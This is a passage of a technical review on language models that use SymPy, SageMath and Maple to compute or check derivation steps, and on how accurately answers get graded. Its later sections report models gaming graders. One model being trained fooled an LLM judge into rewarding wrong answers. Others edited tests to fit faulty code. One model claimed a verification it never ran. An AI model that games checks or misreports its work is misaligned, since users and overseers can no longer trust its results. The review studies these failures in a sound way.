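The model that writes a derivation can also operate the algebra system. It writes a command, and a program runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. After reading the output, the model may write the next line of the derivation, correct the command or try another calculation. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on the number of calls.

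### Computing a step or checking it

The model can use this loop to compute a step or to check one it has already written. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, the paper that introduced the TPBench problems, give an example of computing. With $x$ for the product of the two original variables, the task is to find the leading real term, for small $x$, of

$$F=-1+\left(1+ix+\tfrac{59}{15}x^2\right)^5e^{-ix-\frac{85}{6}x^2}.$$

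The models o1 and o3-mini mostly expanded the exponential only to second order, because they assumed that the answer would be proportional to $x^2$. But the real terms of second order cancel, and

$$F=4ix+\tfrac{793}{180}x^4+\dots$$

When the prompt told models to write and run SymPy code for the expression, they could get the right answer.

To check a step, the model would write its own $x^2$ term, decide that the term is worth testing, ask SymPy whether it is correct, and revise the line if it isn't. The model does none of this when SymPy computes the expansion from the start. Better final answers from computing therefore show that SymPy is better at algebra than the model, but not how many errors the model would find in a written derivation or how many correct steps it would reject. Most experiments compare only final answers with and without the tool, so they can't distinguish checking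 from computing.

### From single programs to long sessions

In program-aided language models, introduced in 2023, the model writes a program for the whole problem and a Python interpreter does the arithmetic. In the same year, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 with access to Wolfram Alpha, an online service that answers mathematical questions. ToRA (2024) trained open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to alternate between reasoning and SymPy calls. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) credit ToRA with substantially better results on competition problems. General-purpose models can now use an algebra system from a prompt alone, read its error messages and continue for dozens of calls.

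*SymCode* is closer to the early approach. The model writes one Python script that solves the problem with SymPy. The prompt also calls for assertions, lines that stop the script if a condition fails, for example if a length comes out negative. An extended version, SymCode+, returns any error message to the model and lets it try again. The table compares SymCode+ with the best of three methods that reason in prose.

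| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | 64.4% → 68.8% | 36.8% → 36.8% | 23.3% → 31.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 93.4% → 91.4% | 68.0% → 80.0% | 51.7% → 65.0% |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 88.4% → 93.2% | 24.8% → 38.4% | 11.6% → 21.6% |

The scripts were also short, at 699 tokens on average without retries, while the prose methods used between 1,770 and 2,991.

The researchers tested GPT-5-nano on the 60 AIME problems, removing first the retries and then the assertions. The full method solved 39 problems. It solved 37 without retries and about 35 without retries or assertions, differences that could be due to chance. The researchers then replaced SymPy with numerical libraries, the comparison mentioned in the previous section.

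It is also unclear how the assertions helped at that stage, because without retries a failed assertion only stops the script and can't correct a wrong answer. The prompt also asks the model to discard invalid solutions, which may explain the difference. *SymCode* warns that a script can pass its own assertions and still be wrong if they are weak.

### Telling the model to check every step

Chung and colleagues told models to break each calculation into small steps and write SymPy code to verify each result. This found and corrected mistakes on a few easy problems, but more often it disrupted the reasoning and made the results worse. On complicated problems, the models had trouble finding steps that SymPy could check.

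This evidence is thin. Chung and colleagues give no figures, and in their introduction they describe the outcome more mildly, as hardly any improvement. They found the results too unstable to pursue in that paper.

They explain the failure partly by the type of problem. Checking decimal arithmetic would be straightforward, but their problems need more complicated algebra. They also suspect that models have seen few examples of such checks in training, because theorists use Mathematica to check their work but rarely write down how. Models tested on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, had also been prompted to verify their work with Python, but advanced models barely did so.

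The expansion of $F$ suggests another reason. SymPy helped there because a person had already chosen the expression and asked for its value, whereas in the checking trial the model had to find such expressions itself while solving the problem. The same eight researchers later gave the checking to a separate agent, Gao and colleagues' SymPy verifier, which can't interrupt the derivation but still has to choose what to test.

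### SageMath on research-level problems

In a much larger experiment, Snopov and Magai tested 15 models with and without SageMath on 133 problems from RealMath, a benchmark drawn from recent research papers. One of the 15, Fugu-Ultra, is a system that coordinates several models. Each answer was a number or a formula, graded by symbolic comparison or, if that failed, by a panel of language models.

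In the condition with tools, a model could make up to 15 calls per problem, either to run SageMath code or to look something up in the SageMath documentation. Every model solved more problems with tools, by 9.7 percentage points on average. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tokens per problem with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 75.2% | 34,000 |
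| Fugu-Ultra | 66.9% | 72.9% | 70,000 |
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 42.1% | 69.9% | 230,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 52.6% | 63.2% | 240,000 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 57.1% | 58.6% | 205,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | 38.3% | 55.6% | 556,000 |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.1% | 42.9% | 39,000 |

The gains range from 1.5 points (two problems) for Kimi to 27.8 points (37 problems) for Qwen. Based on the figures for individual models, the seven open-weight models gained 13.3 points on average and the eight closed ones 6.5. (The paper gives 15.3 for the open-weight group, which matches its figures only if one leaves out Kimi.) Tool use multiplied the number of tokens by 4.5 to 99, and using more tokens wasn't associated with better results. GPT-5.5 solved the most problems with the fewest tokens.

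All 15 models improved, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the average gain. But Snopov and Magai point out that they can't attribute the gain to SageMath alone, because the models with tools also had the documentation, a different prompt and many turns to think. Qwen, for example, used about 2,300 tokens per problem without tools and 99 times as many with them, while SageMath's calculations took up only 4% of its solving time. Much of its gain may come from thinking for longer. One could test this by giving the model the same loop and token budget without SageMath.

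The choice of problems also favours the tool, because a language model selected those for which it judged SageMath useful. The gain varied by field, from 18.7 points in combinatorics to 2.2 in partial differential equations, which are closer to physics.

The strongest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, typically finished within three or four rounds, while several weaker ones used up all their calls on most problems. Snopov and Magai suggest that the strong models mainly verify answers they have already reached by reasoning, while the weaker ones search for an answer by computation. If so, part of the gain comes from checking. But they infer this from how long the sessions were, and don't report how often a model changed its answer after a SageMath result contradicted it.

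A model can also use SageMath to experiment. One problem concerns permutations of the numbers 1 to $2n$ that are their own inverse, alternately fall and rise, starting with a fall, and contain no increasing subsequence of four numbers. The task is to express how many there are in terms of the Motzkin numbers, which begin $M_0=1$, $M_1=1$, $M_2=2$ and continue 4, 9, 21, 51. GPT-5.5 had SageMath list these permutations for small $n$ and got the counts 1, 2, 6, 14, 35 and 89. It then computed more terms and looked for a combination of Motzkin numbers that fitted:

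$$M_{n+1}-2M_{n-1}+M_{n-3}.$$

For $n=5$ this gives $51-18+2=35$. The formula matches the published one, so the answer counts as correct, but agreement on a finite list doesn't prove the formula. If one takes Motzkin numbers with a negative index as zero, the formula fails at $n=1$, where it gives 0 although there is one such permutation.

### Failed calls and recovery

Snopov and Magai also counted 2,547 calls that ended in a Python error across all models, ranging from 31 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 459 for DeepSeek V3.2. The most common type, with 786 cases, involved mishandling SageMath's own mathematical objects, such as combining incompatible ones. Another 664 errors involved undefined names. Many models referred to variables from earlier calls, which no longer existed because every call starts a fresh interpreter. Grok 4.3 produced 248 of the 336 syntax errors, mostly by trying to fit loops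 on a single line.

Other calls exceeded the 45-second limit. This happened to 41% of Claude Sonnet 5's calls, and the model tended to respond by trying a variant of the same infeasible calculation. After a failed call, its next call succeeded only 16% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-5.5. Snopov and Magai found that models differ much more in this recovery rate than in how often their calls fail. Sonnet 5 still benefited from the algebra system despite its poor recovery, improving from 59.4% to 66.9%.

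All these failures produce an error message or a timeout, which at least signals that something went wrong. But if the model enters a valid command for the wrong problem, the algebra system returns a normal result.

### Maple and cosmological perturbations

In *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, Hell and Thiele (2026) studied mistakes of this kind by connecting Claude Opus 4.6 to Maple and giving it nine problems about modified theories of gravity. One concerned a well-known model of the early universe. They based the other eight on a recent framework so that the literature would contain no worked solutions.

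Each problem specifies a theory by its action (the integral of its Lagrangian) and gives a background, such as a uniformly expanding universe. The task is to find which small perturbations of this background can evolve independently. One writes each field as its background value plus $\varepsilon$ times a perturbation, and expands the action in powers of $\varepsilon$. The term proportional to $\varepsilon$ vanishes if the background satisfies the equations of motion. The $\varepsilon^2$ term governs the perturbations. Some perturbations don't evolve independently, and one eliminates them by solving the equations that relate them to the others.

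Claude could take up to 100 turns and restart Maple whenever it got stuck. Hell and Thiele tried four kinds of material in the prompt and graded the solutions themselves.

| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Problems solved, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten worked examples with Maple code | 60,000 | 5 |
| Three representative examples | 18,000 | 5 |
| Three examples adapted to earlier failures | 24,000 | 7 |
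| A written description of the method, without code | 2,000 | 3 |

Worked examples clearly changed how Claude used Maple. With only the written description, it did much of the work itself instead of using Maple. On one problem it never settled on an approach and ran no Maple calculations.

The other differences are harder to interpret, because Claude attempted each problem only once with each prompt. Hell and Thiele also adapted the three examples after seeing Claude fail on these nine problems, so the result of seven out of nine doesn't show how well the adapted prompt would work on new problems.

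Claude noticed most of the branches of background solutions. Hell and Thiele had designed the problems to have several and had expected it to overlook them.

### Mistakes that Maple accepts

In three of the four failures with ten examples, Claude omitted a constraint. The theories involved contain higher time derivatives, which one can remove by giving a derivative its own name. A simpler case is a particle with the Lagrangian

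$$L=\tfrac12\ddot q^2.$$

The Lagrangian $\frac12\ddot q^2$ gives an equation of motion in which the fourth derivative of $q$ is zero. Its solution needs four initial conditions, so the system has two degrees of freedom, one for every two conditions. Writing $v$ for $\dot q$ turns the Lagrangian into $\frac12\dot v^2$, which by itself describes an ordinary free particle with position $v$ and only one degree of freedom. Keeping the relation between $v$ and $q$ requires adding a term $\lambda(v-\dot q)$, where $\lambda$ is a new variable whose equation enforces $v=\dot q$. Maple can derive the equations of motion with or without this term, and in both cases they are correct for the Lagrangian it received.

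In some runs, Claude also left the background equations unsolved or didn't insert them into the action. This is like calculating a pendulum's small swings around an angle at which it can't rest. Hell and Thiele passed two solutions with this fault because it hardly affected the final expression, but they warn that it could easily have spoiled a more complicated calculation. Maple can detect the fault. One of the worked examples inserts the background equations into the first-order action and confirms that the result is zero. But this test runs only if the model calls it, and the test would not catch the other mistakes described here.

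Three of the problems asked for perturbations around a "flat background". Hell and Thiele meant the non-expanding spacetime of special relativity, but cosmologists also call an expanding universe flat if its space obeys Euclidean geometry. With the three representative examples, Claude chose the expanding universe for all three problems. With the ten examples, it solved one of them correctly, decided that the result was too trivial, and redid the calculation for a curved spacetime. Maple accepts both backgrounds as input. The adapted prompt included a sentence explaining which background was meant, and Claude then solved all three problems.

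But the adapted prompt led to a new mistake. In both of its remaining failures, Claude perturbed the metric but kept a scalar field fixed at its background value. This is like calculating the vibrations of two coupled pendulums while holding one of them still. Hell and Thiele had replaced the only example in the set that perturbed a scalar field with one that had higher derivatives. A short program could compare the fields in the action with the list of perturbed fields, but Maple doesn't do this automatically.

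One solution that passed relied on a condition that Claude didn't mention. To avoid higher derivatives, it replaced a function $f(R)$ of the spacetime curvature $R$ by

$$f(\chi)+f'(\chi)(R-\chi),$$

where $\chi$ is a new field. The equation for $\chi$ is $f''(\chi)(R-\chi)=0$, which gives $\chi=R$ only where $f''$ is not zero. This is generic validity again, and Maple will carry out the rest of the calculation whether or not the condition holds.

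### What stronger models are likely to change

The early 2025 checking trial is probably the most outdated result, because models then barely used a tool to verify their work, even when prompted. In Snopov and Magai's study, every model made at least 435 SageMath calls over the 133 problems. But neither Snopov and Magai nor Hell and Thiele told a model to check each written step, so we don't know whether that instruction would still do harm.

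Failed calls should also become rarer. The four models with the best results had only 31 to 38 Python errors each. The gain from computing steps may shrink too, as models make fewer algebra mistakes. GPT-5-nano already did slightly better on MATH-500 without SymPy. But GPT-5.5 had the best result without tools in the SageMath study and still gained 7.5 points with them, so the gain hasn't disappeared for strong models on hard problems.

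Hell and Thiele's success rates apply to one model with its thinking mode turned off. They reran four failures with 1,024 tokens of thinking and all four failed again, but that is a small allowance for calculations of this length. A stronger model may well check what "flat" means or perturb every field, but Maple would still calculate from whatever Lagrangian the model enters.

As algebra slips become rarer, mistakes in setting up the problem may make up a larger share of the remaining errors. *SymCode* reports such a shift in GPT-5-nano's errors on AIME. With the best prose method, 41.4% of errors were arithmetic mistakes and 34.5% were faulty logic. With SymPy scripts, 56.2% came from misreading the problem and 31.3% from using SymPy's functions incorrectly. The percentages for the scripts are consistent with a sample of 16 errors, fewer than the reported accuracy implies, so they are only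 a rough guide. An incorrect function call often stops the script with an error message, but a script for a misread problem can finish and print an answer.

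## What large-scale answer grading shows about symbolic equality checks

Most of the experiments above count solved problems and provide little information about how often the check itself was wrong. Programs that grade final answers provide better figures. A benchmark collects thousands of answers, and a training run that rewards correct answers needs far more, so people can't grade them all by hand. Instead, a program compares each answer with a reference answer, using the same translation and zero test as a step check. Several research groups have estimated this procedure's error rates by having people or language models regrade the results.

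### One answer through a grader

*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced QFT-Bench, a set of 75 quantum field theory problems. One problem asks for the central charge $c$ of a two-field system in terms of a parameter $\lambda$. The central charge is a number that characterises the theory. The reference answer is $c=1-3(2\lambda-1)^2$, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered $c=-12\lambda^2+12\lambda-2$.

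The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box so that the grader can find it. The grader then has to drop the "$c=$" and translate the rest. Even this short formula can cause an error, because `lambda` is a reserved word in Python and can't be a variable name. SymPy then subtracts one answer from the other and simplifies the difference.

```python
>>> from sympy import symbols, simplify
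>>> lam = symbols('lambda')
>>> simplify((-12*lam**2 + 12*lam - 2) - (1 - 3*(2*lam - 1)**2))
0
```

Suppose a problem asks for a propagator whose denominator is $p^2+m^2$, and a model writes $p^2+m^2-i\varepsilon$, with the infinitesimal $\varepsilon$ that physicists often keep there. The difference between the two expressions doesn't simplify to zero, so the grader sends the answer to a judge, the language model Claude Opus 5. The judge receives the question, the reference solution and the model's solution. It is instructed to ignore such an $i\varepsilon$, but to reject $m^2$ if the problem asked for $m$.

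An answer can also fail before it reaches SymPy. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly found both vacuum states of a supersymmetric model but didn't box them, so the grader marked the answer wrong. Among the higher-scoring half of the language models, 31.5% of failures involved a missing box, an incomplete answer or a quantity other than the one requested. Calculation errors made up 21.6%.

### How many answers each stage settled

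Snopov and Magai graded the answers in their SageMath study in a similar way. They also required each model to write its answer in SymPy's syntax, so the answer didn't have to be translated from LaTeX. If SymPy didn't accept an answer, three language models voted on it. The table compares the two graders. The percentages for QFT-Bench are calculated from the scores that Liu and colleagues give for each of 39 models with and without the judge.

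| | QFT-Bench | SageMath study |
|---|---|---|
| Answers graded | 2,925 | 3,990 |
| Accepted by SymPy | 62% | 39% |
| Passed on to model judges | 38% | 61% |
| Accepted by the judges, as a share of those passed on | 51% | 31% |
| Missed by SymPy, as a share of all answers finally accepted | 24% | 32% |

If the judges were right, SymPy alone would have rejected between a quarter and a third of the correct answers. Snopov and Magai attribute most of their cases to equivalent answers written in different forms.

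These false rejections don't affect all models equally. GPT-6.1-Sol solved all 75 problems of QFT-Bench according to the full grader, but SymPy accepted only 68% of its answers. SymPy accepted the same share of answers from GLM-5, which had a final score of 85%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 85% with SymPy alone and 99% with the judge. Ranking models by SymPy alone would therefore partly measure how closely each model's way of writing formulas matches the reference. In the SageMath study, the share of credited answers that depended on the judges ranged from 23% to 44% across models. Snopov and Magai therefore warn against reading much into small score differences.

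Three experts in quantum field theory checked a random sample of 60 responses for Liu and colleagues. They disagreed with Claude Opus 5 as the judge on one response (98% agreement) and with GPT-5.6 on five (92%). But SymPy accepted about two thirds of the answers from the sampled models, so only around 20 of the 60 would have needed a judge. If all the disagreements fell among those 20, the judge's error rate on them was about 5% for Opus 5 and 25% for GPT-5.6.

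Snopov and Magai inspected 30% of the answers that reached their judges and let the human verdict decide, but they don't report how often it differed from the judges' verdict. The three judges were unanimous in 97.2% of cases. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than the human comparison would be, since all three received the same instructions, including one to lean towards accepting an answer that differs only by a "harmless neutral factor". A judge might mistake a factor of 2 in a decay rate for such a factor. The three judges were also among the models the study tested.

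Snopov and Magai calculate that SymPy alone gave the right verdict in 81.3% of cases. They measured this against the grader's final verdict, but the grader never rechecks an answer that SymPy accepted, so any false acceptance by SymPy is counted as correct.

### Error rates of Math-Verify and similar programs

Finding false acceptances requires verdicts that don't depend on the program under test. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label 8,000 answers to mathematics problems as right or wrong. They compared 1,000 of these labels with human judgments and found that they closely matched. They then used part of this data to test three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, a free Hugging Face program that converts answers into SymPy expressions.

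More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average. That share fell to 78% on the hardest of the four problem sets, and Math-Verify accepted only 47% of correct answers on a separate set of general science questions.

The 99% is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It depends partly on how many answers were wrong to begin with, so a checker with this score can still accept more than 1% of the wrong answers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct and a checker accepts 86% of them, or 688. If 99% of all the answers it accepts are correct, it has also accepted about seven wrong answers, or 3.5% of the 200 wrong ones.

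False rejections became more common as the models improved. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and have more equivalent forms. A checker that works well on answers from current models may therefore do worse on answers from stronger ones.

Some false rejections have nothing to do with algebra. *TinyV* (2025) classifies those made by another rule-based checker. In one, the two answers are `f(x) = 2 x` and `f(x)=2x`, which differ only in spacing. In another, the reference answer is the set $(-\infty,-3)\cup(3,+\infty)$ and the model omits the plus sign before the last infinity. These programs compare text at some stage, and a parser that recognised both forms would avoid the mistake.

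Units and context are harder. A rule-based checker may reject 180 minutes when the reference is 3 hours, or 90° when it is $0.5\pi$. In the second case, only the question shows that the number is an angle. Intervals can also cause trouble when one side gives a range and the other a number. The reference for one problem in the SageMath study, the travel time of an orbit between two bodies, is

$$2.42710599795\le T\le2.42710599796.$$

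GPT-5.5 answered 2.42710599795514, which lies inside the range, but subtracting a number from a pair of inequalities doesn't give zero.

A checker can also misread the reference answer. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that, in a training run that used Math-Verify, parsing the reference directly could change the expression. The developers fixed this by putting the reference in a box, like the model's answer. They also found that Math-Verify could still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

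### Model judges under pressure

In tests by Huang and colleagues, adding a model judge after the rule-based checker raised the acceptance rate for correct answers by about three percentage points, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the combined grader averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rule-based checker alone.

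The judge in that run was a small general-purpose model. Huang and colleagues then trained it further to recognise correct answers, and it did better than before on a fixed set of answers but worse as a grader while another model was being trained. That model found patterns that made the judge accept wrong answers, so its rewards rose without a matching rise in correct answers. In later tests, even empty characters or garbled text fooled judges that write out their reasoning, while judges that only output a verdict were more robust.

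A checker's error rate on a fixed set of answers may not hold once a model can try many answers and keep the ones that pass. A rule-based zero test is harder to exploit this way because garbled text normally fails to parse.

### Grading by numerical test cases

TPBench avoids both symbolic simplification and model judges in its main scores. Chung and colleagues ask the model to write its final formula as a Python function, then run this function and the reference on the same inputs. In one problem, a photon of energy $E$ scatters off an electron at rest through an angle $\theta$, and the task is to find its new angular frequency:

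$$\omega=\left[\frac{\hbar}{E}+\frac{\hbar}{mc^2}(1-\cos\theta)\right]^{-1}.$$

A model can write this formula in any equivalent form, since grading checks only the formula's values. The function takes $\hbar$, $c$ and the electron mass $m$ as arguments, so it works in any consistent system of units. Code that crashes or runs for more than 30 seconds counts as wrong.

The choice of inputs determines which mistakes the test can find. If a model writes $1+\cos\theta$ by mistake, its formula still gives the correct value at 90°. If it leaves out the second term, the error at that angle is only four parts in a million for visible light of 2 eV, small enough to pass under a loose tolerance, but 10% for an X-ray photon of 50 keV. Chung and colleagues choose inputs from different parameter ranges to expose such mistakes.

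*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a model on synthetic problems. Frontier models wrote the problems, the reference code and typically five test inputs per problem. Random inputs had often fallen outside the physically allowed range, so the researchers prompted the generating model to stay within it. As a result, the probability bound for random evaluation doesn't apply to these tests.

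Woodward and colleagues argue that false acceptances are highly improbable, because a wrong formula would have to match the reference to within $10^{-6}$ at every input. For most formulas with values around 1, this is convincing. But the tolerance is absolute, so it means little for very small quantities. For example, the cross-section for turning an electron and a positron into a pair of muons is, at leading order and well above the muon mass,

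$$\sigma=\frac{4\pi\alpha^2}{3s},$$

where $\alpha\approx1/137$ and $s$ is the square of the total energy. At 50 GeV this is $8.9\times10^{-8}$ in units of GeV⁻², and a function that always returned zero would pass. For very large values the problem is reversed. Near $10^{12}$, neighbouring floating-point numbers are about 0.0001 apart, so two correct functions can fail to agree because they round differently. A tolerance relative to the size of the reference value would avoid both problems. Some tasks also have a yes-or-no answer, which a model can guess, although the researchers didn't observe this.

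They estimate that their grader falsely rejects at most 0.065% of answers, based on 91 technical failures in 140,058 graded attempts. This figure isn't comparable with the 14% that Huang and colleagues found, because it covers only cases in which the reference code or the grader broke down. It leaves out correct derivations that the model turned into faulty code or code that ran longer than ten seconds. It also leaves out cases where the reference code runs normally but is wrong. In one case they found, the reference code worked for only some of the test inputs, and the grader rejected better code from other models.

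The problems fix conventions such as the sign of the metric and the normalisation of Fourier transforms, so that all correct answers agree numerically and none is rejected for using another valid convention. The model therefore does not have to choose conventions, as it would in a research calculation. In a few problems, the stated conventions also revealed part of the solution method. After Woodward and colleagues corrected these problems, the validation score fell from about 60 to 54.

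### From final answers to intermediate steps

Step checks will probably produce false rejections too, because they use the same parsers and zero tests as answer grading. If each correct step independently had a 14% chance of being rejected, a correct 20-step derivation would have a 5% chance of passing. The actual rejection rate could be lower, because both sides of a step usually come from the same author and use the same symbols, while a grader compares formulas by different authors.

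Benchmark designers select problems with answers that are easy to compare. Snopov and Magai started from 633 problems and kept about 300 whose answers they could express in SymPy. Chung and colleagues excluded problems whose final answers contain tensors, derivatives, integrals or manifolds, but these objects occur throughout the solutions. They can be hard to compare because the same object can have many correct formulas. For example, the spacetime around a black hole has infinitely many, one for each choice of coordinates.

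The low rate of false acceptances is less likely to carry over to step checks. A grader accepts a wrong final answer only if it matches a reference that someone worked out separately, whereas a step check usually compares one line of the derivation with another. In the damped oscillator with the stray factor of 2, every step after the error passes, but a grader with the reference decay rate $b/2m$ rejects the final $b/m$. References can also be wrong, as the experts who reviewed CMT-Benchmark found, but they rarely contain the same mistakes as the model's answers.

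Checking each step can find mistakes that grading only the final answer misses, because an incorrect derivation can still end in a correct answer. Liu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to look for such cases in QFT-Bench. On average across the 39 models, it flagged 7.2% of the correct answers as having a derivation that didn't support them. Human experts agreed with its judgments on this question only 73% of the time, so the figure is rough.

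The central charge is one of these cases. Before giving its correct answer, Opus 4.6 had written an expression for $c/2$ that amounts to

$$\lambda^2+(\lambda-1)^2-2\lambda(\lambda-1)=1,$$

which would make $c$ equal to 2 for every $\lambda$. On the next line it wrote $c/2=-6\lambda^2+6\lambda-1$, citing "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)". At $\lambda=2$ the two expressions are 1 and −13, so SymPy would reject the claim that they are equal. Someone still has to state that claim. The fixed program built by Elimelech and colleagues would skip both lines, because $c$ appears only on the left of each equation and $\lambda$ only on the right.

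## Whether a check still works when the model writes the checking code

If a language model writes both a derivation and the code that checks it, the same misunderstanding can go into both, and the computer algebra system returns a correct result for the wrong claim. In the dark-matter halo problem, several scripts from Gao and colleagues' agent started from the solution's flawed formulas. The model chooses which claim to test, how to compute it and what output counts as a pass, and a mistake in any of these can let a wrong step through.

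### How a script can pass a wrong step

The damped oscillator from the first section shows the main ways this happens. Its equation is $\ddot x+\gamma\dot x+\omega_0^2x=0$ with $\gamma=b/m$. One faulty derivation omits the division by 4 under the square root, and another has $2\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$ in the equation of motion.

A script can compare the model's result with itself:

```python
>>> from sympy import symbols, sqrt, simplify
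>>> g, w = symbols('gamma omega_0', positive=True)
>>> r = -g/2 + sqrt(g**2 - w**2)          # division by 4 missing
>>> expected = -g/2 + sqrt(g**2 - w**2)   # copied from the solution
>>> simplify(r - expected)
0
```

This check is vacuous because it would pass for any $r$. In a long script, the copy is harder to spot because `expected` may come from a function the model defined many lines earlier.

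A script can also encode the same wrong premise as the derivation. As the first section showed, the wrong root passes if the script starts from the model's equation with $2\gamma$. The same root fails if the script starts from the force law:

```python
>>> m, k, b = symbols('m k b', positive=True)
>>> r = -b/m + sqrt(b**2/m**2 - k/m)      # wrong root, original constants
>>> (m*r**2 + b*r + k).subs({m: 1, b: 5, k: 9})   # the force law
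5
```

One nonzero value is enough to refute the claim. The numbers 1, 5 and 9 only serve to make the square root a whole number.

Another possibility is that the script tests an easier claim than the one in the derivation. The two roots of the characteristic equation must add up to $-\gamma$, and a model may check that instead of substituting a root:

```python
>>> s = sqrt(g**2 - w**2)                 # division by 4 missing
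>>> (-g/2 + s) + (-g/2 - s) + g
0
```

The sum of the roots is right, but the square root cancels out of it, so the check would pass with any expression under the square root sign. The product of the roots must be $\omega_0^2$, and checking that would reveal the mistake.

In a numerical check, the tolerance can hide the difference. With $m=1$ kg, $k=1$ N/m and $b=0.2$ kg/s, the equation with $2\gamma$ gives an angular frequency of $\sqrt{0.96}$, while the true value is $\sqrt{0.99}$:

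```python
>>> from math import isclose
>>> isclose(0.96**0.5, 0.99**0.5, rel_tol=0.02)
True
```

Sampling only weak friction has the same effect, because the two frequencies approach each other as $b$ gets smaller. The decay rates differ by a factor of 2 however weak the friction is.

A script can count a crash as a pass:

```python
>>> def passes(test):
...     try:
...         return test() is not False
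...     except Exception:
...         return True
...
>>> passes(lambda: simplify(r**2 + gamma*r + w**2) == 0)
True
```

The friction symbol is called `g` in this session, so using `gamma` raises an error and SymPy never evaluates the claim. The function also accepts `None`, which SymPy's `equals` returns when it can't determine whether two expressions are equal.

Finally, a model can edit the script until it passes:

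```python
>>> r = -g/2 + sqrt(g**2 - w**2)
>>> simplify(r**2 + g*r + w**2)
3*gamma**2/4
>>> simplify(r**2 + g*r + w**2 - 3*g**2/4)   # "corrected" equation
0
```

The original test found the error, but someone who sees only the last run will see the root reported as correct. A model can even report a verification it never carried out, as the physicist Matthew Schwartz found in a research calculation.

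### Failed self-checks in finite-element code

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied how often such things happen in code for the finite-element method, which divides an object into small pieces to calculate how it deforms or vibrates. This code is numerical, so their percentages don't carry over to symbolic checks, but the models had the same job of writing code, testing it and deciding when it was right.

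Six models each attempted 17 programming tasks five times in each of two agent programs, which let them run and revise their code. Of the 1,020 runs, 926 ended with a submitted program, and 249 of those programs (27%) failed the researchers' independent tests. Hamdi and colleagues then examined what was wrong with the models' own checks in these 249 runs. One run can appear in several rows of the table.

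| Weakness in the model's own checks | Share of the 249 runs |
|---|---|
| Relevant cases or outputs left untested | 73.1% |
| Reliance on general properties that wrong code can also have | 70.3% |
| Test and program share an error or an unproven assumption | 28.5% |
| Test, or reading of its result, changed to fit the program | 12.0% |
| Program changed after the last test | 6.0% |
| Test conditions too loose to detect real errors | 4.4% |

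GPT-5.6 Luna wrote one of the loose conditions while simulating a vibrating structure. The condition allowed an absolute error larger than the expected displacement, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. The submitted program failed all six independent tests.

On a finite-element task, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results. This is the same mistake as checking the oscillator against the equation with $2\gamma$. On another task, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a cube with straight edges, and the solver failed on a distorted mesh.

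The most common weaknesses come from testing too little, and more varied tests could fix them. An error that appears in both the derivation and the checking code is harder to fix, because a model that has misread a parameter will repeat the misreading in every further test.

Three language models labeled each case. They all agreed on 104, and a fourth model decided the other 145, so the percentages are approximate. The researchers didn't examine the checks in successful runs, and those checks may have been just as weak.

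### A sound verifier with the wrong input

Yin's SymPy agent, discussed earlier, is a symbolic example. Its verifier passed all its tests, but the agent still solved fewer problems than the model alone. The study was small, and its single author designed the verifier's tests himself and used one family of models.

The study is more useful for its individual failures. One problem had two correct parameter values, $a=0$ and $a=2$, but the agent proposed only $a=2$. Substituting this value in SymPy confirmed that it was a solution but couldn't reveal the missing one. Another SymPy check tested whether the answer was complete by solving the equation and comparing the whole set of solutions, and it rejected the answer.

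In other cases the model under test had stated the condition to verify, so the verifier could be testing the wrong condition. Yin therefore distinguishes a merely external reference from an independent one. He counts a second language model's answer as external but not independent, because the second model may make mistakes for the same reasons as the first.

### What self-written checks do catch

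Many mistakes in derivations are slips in carrying out a step rather than misunderstandings. A model may write the correct characteristic equation and then drop the division by 4 while solving it. If it types the same equation into SymPy and substitutes its root, the remainder is $3\gamma^2/4$ instead of zero, which shows that the root is wrong. Although the model wrote both the derivation and the check, the wrong step would pass only if the model made a matching mistake in the code.

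Hamdi and colleagues found that letting models test their own work helped more often than it hurt. Compared with writing the program in one go, using the simpler of the two agent programs raised the success rate in 41 of 102 combinations of model and task and lowered it in 12. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 32.9% to 65.9% correct. Part of this gain probably comes from fixing crashes, which doesn't require checking the mathematics.

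Yin's agent also corrected some answers. In one problem, it found the correct interval $[0,1]$ but changed it to $[-1,1]$ when combining its partial results. A check of the final answer caught the error, which no check of the individual steps could have done.

Letting a model check its own algebra makes sense as long as nobody treats a passing check as independent confirmation of the premises.

### Correlated errors

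One precaution is to have a different program or model do the checking. This helps less the more often the two make the same mistakes.

Software engineers have studied this problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every program on a million random inputs.

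The programs were individually reliable, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input fewer than 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

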